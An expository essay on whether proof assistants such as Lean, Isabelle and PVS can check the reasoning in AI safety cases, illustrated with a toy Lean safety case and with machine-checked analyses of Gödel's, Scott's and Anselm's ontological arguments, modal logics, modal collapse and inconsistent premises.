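# Can Interactive Theorem Provers Check the Arguments in AI Safety Cases?

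## Safety cases, theorem provers and what it means to check an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for reactors, railways, oil platforms and weapons, and since 2024 some AI developers have begun to plan them for their models. An interactive theorem prover, also called a proof assistant, is a program that checks every step of a proof that a person or an AI writes in a formal language. Its main users are mathematicians and software engineers, but since about 2011 philosophers and logicians have also used it to check arguments taken from prose, including Gödel's and Anselm's proofs that God exists. A safety case is also largely a prose argument, so a theorem prover can be used on it in the same way. How much this can establish depends on what "checking" an argument means,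 and people use the word in at least three different senses.

### Where safety cases come from

Reviewers of a safety case presume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a case must contain: objectives (what has to hold for the system to count as safe enough), arguments that the objectives hold, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions the case covers). Usually the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. "Assurance case" is the broader term for arguments with the same structure about safety, security or any other property.

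Safety cases are a mostly British practice that developed in response to accidents. As Rushby (2015) recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the UK nuclear industry began to use them for reactor designs after the Windscale fire of 1957, and an act of 1965 made them a legal requirement. The rationale came from a 1972 government committee under Lord Robens, which held that whoever creates a risk should control it and that the law should set goals rather than dictate methods. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, illustrates the difference between goals and methods with two old factory rules. One forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device. The other, which is closer in spirit to safety cases, required owners to fence dangerous machinery securely but let them choose how.

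The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people, led the offshore industry to adopt safety cases. Britain's railways adopted them too, and *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists the Clapham rail disaster among the accidents that led to the change. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, according to Rushby. The timing alone is weak evidence that safety cases caused the fall, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. The Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56 asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AISI, the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), later adopted this definition for AI.

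Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about the design, with no explicit argument. In the late 1970s, British engineers were evaluating an American reactor whose emergency shutdown depended on computers. They found no good way to fit a computer into the narrative, so they began to require an argument showing how the evidence met the goals. These arguments were written in ordinary prose and were hard to follow. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, reported in 1995 that they often found a convincing argument in industrial safety cases, but only after annotating and cross-referencing the text themselves.

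### How the argument looks on paper

Diagrams were the remedy, and two notations became common: Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the London firm Adelard. Both break a top-level claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. GSN calls a claim a goal, a step of argument a strategy and an item of evidence a solution, and gives each its own shape. The standard example from the GSN community, which Rushby reproduces, concerns a control system. Part of it runs as follows, in simplified wording:

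```
GOAL  The control system is acceptably safe to operate
 |
 +-- GOAL  Every hazard on the list is gone or under sufficient control
 |     |
 |     STRATEGY  Argue hazard by hazard
 |     ASSUMPTION  The list of hazards is complete
 |     |
 |     +-- GOAL  Hazard 1 is gone          SOLUTION  formal verification
 |     +-- GOAL  Hazard 2: < 1 in 1,000,000 per year
 |     |                                   SOLUTION  fault tree analysis
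 |     +-- GOAL  Hazard 3: < 1 in 1,000 per year
 |                                         SOLUTION  fault tree analysis
 |
 +-- GOAL  The software's development was as strict as its hazards demand
```

A great deal hangs on the assumption that the list is complete, which takes up one small oval in the original drawing.

CAE diagrams have much the same content, but they use different shapes, and their arrows run up from the evidence instead of down from the goal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three elements of CAE. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. An argument is the rule that links the claim to what supports it. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, uses the same vocabulary in its guidance to inspectors.

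In practice, GSN and CAE differ in how much justification each step needs. GSN lets authors connect a goal directly to its subgoals when the reasoning seems obvious, while CAE requires a justification and a "side-warrant", which states the conditions under which the step holds. Rushby shows why such conditions matter by comparing two arguments of the same form. If no component of a program can raise a runtime error, it may be fair to conclude that the whole program can't either. But we shouldn't conclude that an aeroplane is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Rushby criticises both notations for leaving too much of their meaning undefined, so that two readers can interpret the same diagram differently.

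### AI developers take up the idea

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the surge of interest in safety cases for the most capable AI systems to 2024, when AISI started a research programme on them. AISI could already cite two companies' plans. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its plans for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case reviewed by a red team (people who try to break the safeguards) one of its levels of protection.

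Much of the early work uses an "inability argument", which is an argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch one. They define unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people, translate that into a set of dangerous capabilities, and then cite tests as evidence that the model lacks each of them. AISI has since published a template for such arguments. It calls the template a proof of concept and notes that a full case would also have to cover things like the developer's safety culture.

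In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from releasing models to training them. OpenAI now holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a second member of staff looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still introducing these measures at the time. In 2026, then, AI safety cases are partly working documents and partly a standard that companies are aiming for. Feakins and colleagues, who come from established safety engineering, think AI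 safety cases share the name used in that field but don't follow enough of its method.

A dissenting report relies on a person to find bad reasoning, and people are not very good at that, so there is room for a machine to help. Rushby gives a syllogism that many university students wrongly judge valid: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly. Professionals may not do much better. In a study that Rushby cites, Greenwell and colleagues examined three published assurance cases and found fallacies in all three, and different reviewers found different ones.

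### What the programs do

Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and PVS are the best-known proof assistants. The user states a theorem and then builds a proof, often through short commands called tactics, each of which either completes part of the proof or breaks it into smaller parts. In Lean, for instance, this produces a complete formal proof, which a small part of the program called the *kernel* checks. Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, according to Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026). Everything outside the kernel is treated as untrusted search, so a language model can find a proof by guesswork without harm as long as the kernel accepts the result (errors in kernels do occur, but rarely).

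An *automated prover* searches for a proof by itself. Rushby describes it as routine to use some of these programs on problems with millions of terms. But if a prover stops without finding a proof, we can conclude little, because a proof may exist that the search did not reach.

A *model finder* searches for a counterexample to an argument instead of a proof. In logic, a "model" is a situation in which given formulas are all true, not an AI system. If the program finds a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, called a *countermodel*, the argument is invalid. The argument about roses has a countermodel with only two flowers, a rose that lasts and a tulip that fades. A model finder typically tries small situations first, and a failed search does not show that the argument is valid, since the only countermodels may be larger than any it tried.

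### One argument, four words

Here is a very small safety case. The tests are for dangerous capabilities, so failing them is good news.

1. Every AI model that fails all the tests is safe to release.
2. Model M fails all the tests.
3. Therefore, model M is safe to release.

In Lean it takes a few lines:

```
theorem release (Model : Type) (Fails Safe : Model → Prop) (m : Model)
    (premise1 : ∀ x, Fails x → Safe x)
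    (premise2 : Fails m) :
    Safe m :=
  premise1 m premise2
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and the arrow in the line for premise 1 means "if … then". The last line is the entire proof. It applies premise 1 to M and then supplies premise 2. The two premises correspond to the two kinds of step in a GSN or CAE tree. Premise 1 is a step of reasoning, which people have to defend by discussion, and premise 2 is a report of evidence.

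The kernel accepts this because the argument is *valid*: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. `Fails` and `Safe` are uninterpreted predicates, so the proof can use only what the premises state about them. The kernel would accept the same proof if `Fails` meant "has an even number of parameters" instead of "fails all the tests".

Now suppose that the testers gave M poor tools and too little time, and that with better ones it can help a novice make a weapon. M did fail all the tests and is not safe to release, so premise 1 is false. The kernel accepts the proof exactly as before. The argument is still valid, but it is not *sound*, since a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. (Logicians also call a prover sound, and then they mean that it proves only what follows from its axioms. A sound prover will happily certify an unsound argument.)

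In the opposite case, the report is true but the argument is missing a premise. In conversation, most people would say "M failed all the tests, so it is safe to release", which leaves out premise 1. Without that premise, the Lean proof fails, because premise 2 only supplies a proof of `Fails m` and Lean requires a proof of `Safe m`. A model finder given the same text would return a countermodel whose only object, M, fails the tests and is not safe. The author then has to write down premise 1, where a reviewer can see how strong an assumption it is.

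Premises are *consistent* when they can all be true together. Suppose another chapter of the same safety case adds two premises, that no unmonitored model is safe to release and that M is unmonitored. Each may look reasonable on its own, but together with premises 1 and 2 they imply that M is both safe and not safe to release. In ordinary logic a contradiction proves everything, so the kernel would accept a proof of any conclusion. Rushby calls inconsistency the most egregious flaw an argument can have after bad inference. Machines can help rule it out, because finding one situation in which all the premises hold is enough to show that they are consistent.

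The last term, *faithful*, describes a formalization that means exactly what the prose means. The developer of M might have written "safe to release to registered users, through our own servers, for one year". `Safe m` omits all three conditions. Someone who reads only the theorem could take it to mean that the model's weights can safely be put on the internet, even though the proof contains no error. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk, and it also arises in mathematics. Lean's standard derivative function returns zero wherever a derivative does not exist, so one library theorem about the derivative of a power of *x* holds without conditions that a textbook would have to state. The proof is correct, but a reader who takes the theorem in the textbook's sense will be misled.

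### Three things called checking

Checking a safety argument can mean checking the inference (whether the conclusion follows from the premises), the premises (whether they are true) or the translation (whether the formulas mean what the prose means). A proof assistant directly checks only the inference.

Rushby sees no substitute for human challenge and review of the premises. Any prover will accept "All men are mortal, Spiderman is a man, therefore Spiderman is mortal", and only a reader who knows who Spiderman is can object. In the small safety case above, checking premise 2 means going through the test records, and checking premise 1 means asking what the tests could have missed. The prover can determine what needs this review. Lean can print every axiom on which a theorem depends, and the list also shows whether the proof has a gap, which Lean allows under the placeholder `sorry`.

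Freer and Subramanian advise authors to review the translation's definitions and statements separately from proofs, and to have somebody else read the formal statement before anyone works on proving it. Checking that a formal model matches what it describes takes work even for software. Amazon Web Services keeps a Lean model of Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what, alongside the production code, which is written in Rust. The Lean model exposed four bugs that testing had missed. But the proofs are about the Lean model and customers run the Rust code, so Amazon also compares the two with 100 million automated tests every night. The symbol `Safe` in a formalized safety case can't be tested this way, because it can only be compared with the sentence somebody translated it from.

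## Choosing a logic for "must" and "could"

The small safety case in the last section needed only "for all" and "if … then". Real safety cases are full of "could", "cannot" and "must", and ordinary logic has no symbols for these words. Modal logic adds □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". There are many modal logics, and an argument that is valid in one can be invalid in another, so anyone who formalizes an argument about what could happen has to choose a logic. Some of the clearest evidence about the effect of that choice comes from ontological arguments, which try to prove that God exists from definitions and claims about what is possible. Logicians have run these arguments through theorem provers under several logics and recorded which steps fail in each.

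### Worlds and access

The standard way to give □ and ◇ a meaning uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. An *accessibility relation* specifies, for each world, which worlds count as possible from there. Then:

- □p is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it.
- ◇p is true at a world if p is true at one or more worlds accessible from it.

A formula is valid if it is true at every world. The common logics differ in the conditions they put on access, and each condition makes some extra formula valid.

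| Logic | Condition on access | Formulas this makes valid |
|---|---|---|
| K | none | only those that all these logics share |
| KT | every world has access to itself (reflexive) | □p → p |
| KB | if w has access to v, then v has access to w (symmetric) | p → □◇p |
| S4 | reflexive, and access to v plus access from v to u gives access to u (transitive) | □p → p and □p → □□p |
| S5 | reflexive, symmetric and transitive | all of the above, and ◇p → □◇p |

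K's own principles are modest: every theorem is necessary, and □(p → q) together with □p gives □q.

The formula for KB, p → □◇p, holds whenever accessibility is symmetric. Suppose p is true at w, and let v be any world accessible from w. By symmetry w is accessible from v, so ◇p is true at v. Since v could be any accessible world, □◇p is true at w. But if "accessible" means "can come about from here", accessibility isn't symmetric. Suppose an egg is whole at w and smashed at v. The egg can be smashed but can't become whole again, so v is accessible from w but w is not accessible from v. The egg is whole at w, but it is false at w that whatever happens, it will remain possible for the egg to be whole. KB is therefore the wrong logic for this sense of "possible", though it may be the right one for what is possible in pure logic.

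### Modal logic inside a prover for ordinary logic

Isabelle and PVS have no □ built in. Their language is higher-order logic, in which "for all" can range over properties and functions as well as individual things. The logicians Christoph Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson found a way to reuse it, called a *shallow embedding*. A sentence whose truth varies from world to world becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. The definitions are short enough to give here (λw means "the function that takes w to …"):

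```
i                      possible worlds
σ  =  i ⇒ bool         propositions: functions from worlds to truth values
R  :  i ⇒ i ⇒ bool     accessibility

¬φ       ≡  λw. ¬(φ w)
φ → ψ    ≡  λw. φ w → ψ w
□φ       ≡  λw. ∀v. R w v → φ v
◇φ       ≡  λw. ∃v. R w v ∧ φ v
valid φ  ≡  ∀w. φ w
```

The symbols on the left are modal and those on the right are ordinary. Unfolding the definitions in □∀x P(x) gives `λw. ∀v. ∀x. R w v → P x v`, which contains no □, so existing provers and model finders for higher-order logic can work on it directly. *Notes on Gödel’s and Scott’s variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) states that the translation neither adds nor loses theorems, given a standard generalized semantics for higher-order logic.

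The choice of logic comes down to three lines:

```
Rrefl:   ∀x. R x x
Rsymm:   ∀x y. R x y → R y x
Rtrans:  ∀x y z. R x y ∧ R y z → R x z
```

With all three conditions, the logic is S5. In the proof scripts published as Benzmüller and Scott (2026), *Notes on Gödel’s and Scott’s Variants of the Ontological Argument (Isabelle/HOL dataset)*, the file for S4 leaves out `Rsymm` and the file for K leaves out all three. The argument stays the same, so it takes little work to find out which of the three conditions it needs.

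### Scott's version of Gödel's argument

In spring 1970 Kurt Gödel showed the logician Dana Scott a very brief sketch of a proof that God exists and asked for confidentiality. Scott soon presented a slightly altered version in a seminar, and is still embarrassed about it, as Benzmüller and Scott recount. (One of the alterations happened to remove a contradiction in Gödel's 1970 axioms, which nobody had noticed.)

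The argument has a single uninterpreted predicate, P, for "is a positive property". Gödel said little about what makes a property positive and instead laid down axioms. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel’s Proof of God’s Existence*, give Scott's list, with five axioms (A) and three definitions (D):

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
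| A1 | Either a property or its negation is positive, never both | P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ) |
| A2 | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive | P(φ) ∧ □∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x)) → P(ψ) |
| D1 | A God-like being has every positive property | G(x) ↔ ∀φ(P(φ) → φ(x)) |
| A3 | Being God-like is positive | P(G) |
| A4 | Positive properties are necessarily positive | P(φ) → □P(φ) |
| D2 | An essence of x is a property x has that necessarily implies all x's properties | φ ess x ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y))) |
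| D3 | x exists necessarily if every essence of x necessarily has an instance | NE(x) ↔ ∀φ(φ ess x → □∃y φ(y)) |
| A5 | Necessary existence is positive | P(NE) |

Nothing here ties P to goodness. Benzmüller and Scott also used mirror-image axioms about negative properties to derive that an "Evil-like" being necessarily exists. Its properties are identical to those of the God-like being.

The proof has four stages.

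**Every positive property possibly has an instance.** Suppose φ is positive but nothing could have it. Then nothing is φ at any accessible world, so "everything that is φ is also not-φ" is true at all of them. This means φ necessarily implies its own negation. By A2, the negation is also positive, which contradicts A1.

**Possibly there is a God-like being.** By A3, being God-like is a positive property, so the first stage applies to it.

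**Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being.** Let x be God-like and ψ any property x has. Then ψ must be positive, since otherwise its negation would be positive by A1 and x would have both. By A4, ψ is positive at every accessible world, so anything God-like at those worlds has ψ, which is D2's condition for an essence.

**Necessarily there is a God-like being.** Here q means "there is a God-like being". If q is true at some world, the being there has necessary existence (by A5) and being God-like is its essence, so □q is true there. Hence q → □q holds at every world. We also have ◇q from the second stage, so our world w has access to some world v where q, and therefore □q, is true. If access is symmetric, v also has access to w, so q is true at w. Since q → □q holds at w, □q is true there too.

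### Which stage needs which logic

The first three stages can be proved in K, as Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo found, and so can q → □q. Only the last step, from v back to w, needs a stronger logic, and they used the provers to show that KB is enough. Philosophers had usually set the argument in S5, and some critics had objected to S5's strong principles. KB doesn't require access to be transitive, so doubts about transitivity are no reason to reject this proof.

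This is less of a gain than it sounds, because the argument already depended mainly on symmetry, which lets it infer God's existence in our world from God's existence in a merely possible one. Without symmetry the conclusion does not follow. Nitpick, the model finder in Isabelle, found a countermodel for K with two worlds and one being. The being exists and is God-like at the first world but does not exist at the second. The second world has access to both worlds, while the first has access only to itself. All of Scott's axioms are true in this model, but at the second world it is false that a God-like being necessarily exists. Access is also reflexive and transitive, so the conclusion fails in S4 as well.

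In place of A3, Gödel's notes have the principle that the conjunction of any number of positive properties is positive, which implies A3. With this stronger principle, Benzmüller and Scott found neither a proof nor a countermodel in S4, and the June 2026 scripts still mark the question as open for Gödel's corrected axioms.

### When every truth becomes necessary

A valid argument may prove more than its author wanted. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel noticed in 1987 that Gödel's axioms imply p → □p for every proposition p, so whatever is true is necessarily true. Philosophers call this *modal collapse*. The provers confirmed it for Scott's version, even in KB, and the derivation takes only a few lines.

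Take any truth, for instance that it rained in Bamberg today. By the theorem above, there is a God-like being x. Consider the property "being such that it rained in Bamberg today", which everything has if it rained and nothing has if it didn't. Since x has this property and being God-like is x's essence, every God-like being at any accessible world must have it. There is a God-like being at every accessible world, so it rained in Bamberg today at every accessible world.

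Modal collapse means that nothing could have been otherwise. *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (Benzmüller and Fuenmayor, 2019) mentions two ways to read this result: everything is determined, or there is no free will. The collapse also undermines the formalization. Once "true" and "necessarily true" coincide, *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) states that the premises have only models with exactly one possible world, though strictly there can be several if none has access to another. The operators □ and ◇, which were the reason for using modal logic, then make no difference. Not everyone counts this as a defect, and Benzmüller and Scott think that Gödel probably welcomed it.

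Some philosophers blame the strange property about rain. Higher-order logic allows any formula to define a property, a principle called *comprehension*, and the shallow embedding inherits this principle even though it isn't listed among the axioms. The method can also embed logics without full comprehension, but Benzmüller and Scott leave studying Gödel's argument in such logics to future work.

Others change what P applies to. A property's *extension* at a world is the set of things that have it there, while its *intension* is the rule that gives an extension for each world. P applies to intensions in Scott's version and to extensions in Melvin Fitting's. At a world where it rained, the extension of "being such that it rained" is the set of everything, and belonging to that set at another world doesn't imply that it rained there. C. Anthony Anderson changed Gödel's concept of positive properties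 in another way. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor checked Fitting's and Anderson's versions in Isabelle and found that both avoid the collapse and that they are closely related mathematically, although they look quite different.

### Three axioms instead of five

A more drastic repair came out of experiments with the prover. Scott's axioms imply that the positive properties form an *ultrafilter*. This is a family of sets that contains the whole but not the empty set, is closed under supersets and intersections, and, for every set, contains either that set or its complement. Benzmüller (2020), in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer*, took this consequence as an axiom and found that A1, A4 and A5 could be dropped, along with essence and necessary existence. The last of the ultrafilter conditions also turned out to be unnecessary.

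Benzmüller (2022), in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument*, boils the result down to three axioms:

1. Being different from oneself is not a positive property.
2. Whatever a positive property implies is positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.

Suppose a positive property had no instances. Then everything with that property would, vacuously, be different from itself, so self-difference would be positive by the second axiom. This contradicts the first axiom, so every positive property has an instance, and by the third axiom there is a God-like being. The proof works in K, and K's rule that theorems are necessary lets us put □ in front of the conclusion.

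Nitpick found a countermodel with two worlds and one God-like being, so these axioms do not imply modal collapse. It also found that, oddly, in K they do not imply that a God-like being is *possible*, because a world may have access to no world at all, not even itself. At such a world □p is true and ◇p is false for every p. KT fixes this by adding the principle that whatever is necessary is true, which seems hard to object to.

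The simplified argument needs a weaker logic, but its second axiom is stronger. Under Scott's A2, a positive property φ makes ψ positive only if φ implies ψ at every accessible world. The new axiom requires the implication only at the world in question, where a property that happens to have no instances implies every property. Together with the first axiom, the new axiom comes close to assuming outright that positive properties have instances. Benzmüller first derived it from Scott's axioms, using the theorem that a God-like being exists. The argument now assumes some of what it used to derive from symmetry. Benzmüller asks whether this is "really what Gödel had in mind" and concedes that the simplifications may go too far.

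### Which things exist at which worlds

"For all x" also needs a decision once there are many worlds. A *possibilist* quantifier ranges over every individual at every world. An *actualist* quantifier ranges only over those that exist at the world in question, and Benzmüller and Scott define it with an extra predicate for "x exists at w":

```
∀ᴱx. φ(x)  ≡  λw. ∀x. (x exists at w) → φ x w
∃ᴱx. φ(x)  ≡  λw. ∃x. (x exists at w) ∧ φ x w
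```

Possibilist and actualist quantifiers differ on the Barcan formula, ∀x□φ(x) → □∀xφ(x), which says that if everything is necessarily φ, then necessarily everything is φ. The formula holds with possibilist quantifiers. With actualist quantifiers, Nitpick finds a countermodel with two worlds, since other worlds may contain things that ours lacks. Safety engineers know the same distinction from hazard lists. "We would contain each of these hazards whatever happened" is weaker than "whatever happened, we would contain every hazard", because new circumstances can bring hazards that are not on the list.

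The choice needs even more care in an existence proof. Isabelle's logic requires at least one individual to exist, so with possibilist quantifiers "something exists" is a theorem before the user states any axioms. Benzmüller and Scott therefore use the actualist quantifier in the conclusion. They then reran Scott's argument with only possibilist quantifiers, and again with a mixture that Anderson had recommended. The conclusion and the modal collapse still follow in both versions, so in this argument, at least, the choice makes no important difference.

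### Anselm's argument five times over

The last stage of Scott's proof is much older than Gödel. In the third chapter of the *Proslogion*, written around 1078, Anselm of Canterbury argues that if the greatest conceivable being could be conceived not to exist, it would not be the greatest conceivable being. If g stands for "a being exists than which none is greater" and ◇ for "it is conceivable that", Anselm's sentence becomes ◇¬g → ¬g, which is equivalent to g → □g. This formula and the added premise ◇g match the two formulas at the end of Scott's proof, q → □q and ◇q.

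Rushby (2022), in *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm’s Modal Ontological Argument*, encoded five published versions of the argument in PVS, using the same kind of embedding. The versions come from work by Charles Hartshorne, Norman Malcolm, Robert Adams, Robert Kane, and Günther Eder with Esther Ramharter. All share the premise ◇g.

| Version | Other premise | Conclusion | Access must be |
|---|---|---|---|
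| Eder and Ramharter | g → □g | g | symmetric |
| Kane | □(g → □g) | g | symmetric |
| Hartshorne | □(g → □g), written as "strict implication" | g | symmetric |
| Malcolm | g → □g | □g | symmetric or Euclidean |
| Adams | □(g → □g) | □g | symmetric or Euclidean |

("Euclidean" means that any two worlds accessible from the same world have access to each other, which corresponds to ◇p → □◇p.)

When Rushby gave PVS only the two premises, the proof stopped with one goal left to show. At that point, w had access to v and g was true at v, and the proof would have gone through if v also had access to w. The failed proof was helpful because it identified exactly the missing premise, that access is symmetric. Kane had discussed at length whether one may assume the corresponding axiom, p → □◇p. Rushby argues that this worry is superfluous because the argument concerns logical necessity, S5 is the right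 logic for that, and the axiom is a theorem of S5.

But with symmetry, g → □g implies ◇g → g, so the argument reduces to "if God is possible, God exists; God is possible; therefore God exists". All five versions reduce to this form or to the same form with □g as the conclusion. Rushby calls them trivial, but later added that such a reduction doesn't by itself count against an argument, because in any valid argument the other premises together imply "if the last premise, then the conclusion". His complaint is that the premises here state this conditional so directly.

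The premise ◇g is stronger than it sounds. Anselm's sentence also gives ◇¬g → ¬g, so the equally modest-sounding premise "possibly there is no such being" proves that there is none, and this inference needs no condition on access. Granting both possibilities leads to a contradiction.

One reviewer told Rushby that all this had been common knowledge for forty years. Rushby's answer was a paper that the same journal had published in 1997, in which Dale Jacquette accused Hartshorne of a fallacy. The disputed step goes from g → □g to □¬□g → □¬g. Jacquette rejected the pattern behind it, (α → β) → (□¬β → □¬α), with a counterexample in which α is "snow is red" and β is "2 + 2 = 5". As things are, "if snow is red then 2 + 2 = 5" is true, simply because snow is not red. Necessarily 2 + 2 is not 5. But snow could have been red. PVS separates two claims that look alike on paper:

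```
valid (α → β)  implies  valid (□¬β → □¬α)        provable
valid ((α → β) → (□¬β → □¬α))                   has counterexamples
```

The first means that if α → β is true at *every* world, then so is the other conditional. The second means that at each world where α → β is true, the other conditional is true too. Hartshorne's premise is meant to hold at every world, so he needed only the first, and the step is correct. Jacquette's notation could not distinguish the two. A prover's notation shows the difference, although PVS fills in "valid" automatically and a reader may need to have PVS print the full formula.

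### Premises that came with the logic

The conclusion follows only if access is symmetric, an assumption that appears in neither Anselm's prose nor Scott's five axioms. Gödel's manuscript is only partly explicit about its logic, and Benzmüller and Scott report that Gödel and Scott did not discuss the details when they met. Similarly, the derivation of modal collapse depends on comprehension, which came built into the software. A list of an argument's premises is incomplete if it leaves out assumptions like these.

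Whether the additions are acceptable depends on what the prose means by "possible". Rushby's defence of S5 relies on reading it as logical possibility. An engineer who writes that a valve could stick usually means something narrower, that it can happen from the present state under the stated operating conditions. The smashed egg shows why symmetry is doubtful for this kind of possibility. The same goes for a claim that an AI model "could not" cause severe harm. Someone has to specify which circumstances count as accessible before the choice between K, KB and S5 is meaningful. The conditions on access should then be included as axioms, so that a reviewer can remove one and rerun the model finder. Removing symmetry from Scott's argument produced a countermodel with two worlds and one being, which can be described in a sentence or two of English.

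## Testing whether the premises contradict each other

The full list of premises, including those that came with the logic, can be long, and different people may have written different parts of it. If the premises can't all be true together, any proof from them is worthless, even if a machine has checked it.

Contradictory premises prove everything, as the small safety case showed. Suppose they imply both that model M is safe and that it is not. From "M is safe" it follows that M is safe or the moon is made of cheese, because an "or" sentence needs only one true side. But the premises also imply that M is not safe, so the moon is made of cheese. The same two steps prove any other sentence, and a kernel will accept them.

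Nothing warns the author when premises contradict each other, and the contradiction can even make theorems easier to prove. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, ran six automated provers on 294 theorems about the two arguments. In ten seconds each, the provers together proved 227. But 24 of those came from a version of Gödel's axioms that contradicts itself, so Benzmüller also gives the count without that version, 203 out of 270.

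### Searching from both sides

If a model finder finds a situation in which all the premises are true, the premises are consistent, and the author can inspect that situation. An automated prover can show that the premises are inconsistent. The user asks it for a proof of `False`, a statement that is true in no situation, using only the premises. If it finds one, the premises contradict each other.

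If both searches fail, we don't know whether the premises contradict each other. For example, the premises might say that some incident occurs, that every incident has a later one, and that no sequence of later incidents leads back to an earlier one. These can all be true together, but only if there are infinitely many incidents, so a program that searches only for finite models will never find one.

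Isabelle offers both searches, and its model finder is called Nitpick. Lean's core has no model finder, so when Benzmüller moved the Isabelle scripts to Lean, the 65 Nitpick results remained only as comments. Lean can check a model only after somebody has devised it and described it in Lean.

### The clause missing from Gödel's definition

The best-known contradiction that a prover has found in a philosophical argument is in Gödel's manuscript of 1970. It comes from the definition of an essence, where Scott's version has a clause that Gödel's lacks:

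```
Gödel:  φ ess x  ↔           ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y)))
Scott:  φ ess x  ↔  φ(x)  ∧  ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y)))
```

Scott requires x to have its own essence. According to Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel-Paleo, Scott added the clause for cosmetic reasons.

Without it, the property of being different from oneself, written ∅ below, is an essence of everything by Gödel's definition. Nothing could have this property, so "everything that is ∅ is also ψ" is vacuously true at every world, whatever ψ is. But a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences necessarily has an instance. So for anything to exist necessarily, something would have to be different from itself at every accessible world.

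Deriving a contradiction takes six lines in Isabelle, after a lemma about ∅ (line 0 below). The formal version is in *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1* in the Archive of Formal Proofs. The version below is in words and uses the last section's labels for Scott's axioms and definitions. ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

| Line | Claim | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ is an essence of everything | Gödel's definition of essence |
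| 1 | ∅ is not positive | A1, A2 |
| 2 | It is positive to be such that, if ∅ is one of your essences, then necessarily something is ∅ | A2, A5, D3 |
| 3 | It is positive to be such that necessarily something is ∅ | lines 0 and 2 |
| 4 | It is positive to be such that □⊥ | line 3 |
| 5 | ∅ is positive | line 4, A1, A2 |
| 6 | ⊥ | lines 1 and 5 |

**Line 1.** The property ∅ implies every property, including its own negation. If ∅ were positive, its negation would also be positive by A2, which contradicts A1.

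**Lines 2 and 3.** Necessary existence is positive by A5. By D3, anything that has it meets the condition in line 2, so that condition is also positive by A2. We can then use line 0 to drop the "if".

**Line 4.** Nothing is ∅ at any world, so "necessarily something is ∅" amounts to "necessarily, a contradiction is true".

**Line 5** is the hardest step. □⊥ is true only at a dead end, meaning a world with access to no world. Suppose v is a dead end. A2's condition concerns only accessible worlds, and v has none, so if any property is positive at v, every property is. The property in line 4 is positive at v, so its negation is too, which A1 forbids. Hence there are no dead ends. □⊥ is therefore false at every world, and the property in line 4 is ∅, the property that nothing has at any world.

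The derivation puts no condition on access between worlds, so the axioms are inconsistent even in K, the weakest of the logics in the last section, and therefore also in KB, S4 and S5. Benzmüller had Lean list what the proof depends on. Apart from Lean's own axioms and the symbols of the embedding, the list contains only A1, A2 and A5 (under Gödel's labels) and the assumption that at least one world exists. That assumption is necessary because, if there were no worlds, every formula would be true at every world and the axioms would be consistent.

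### From machine output to a readable argument

Leo-II, an automated prover for higher-order logic, found the contradiction in 2013. According to *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, the program arrived at ∅, the property of being different from oneself, by "blind-guessing": it substituted ∅ for a property variable, although nothing in the formulas it was trying to match required it. That guess is most of the idea, and a person who has thought of ∅ can work out the rest on paper.

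Leo-II's output was much harder to follow than the table above. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that the refutation was time-consuming to understand and verify. They had to rebuild it in Isabelle, where a person can state intermediate steps and have each one checked. They also improved how the embedding hides its technical details, so that readers who don't know higher-order provers see a □ instead of a formula about worlds and access.

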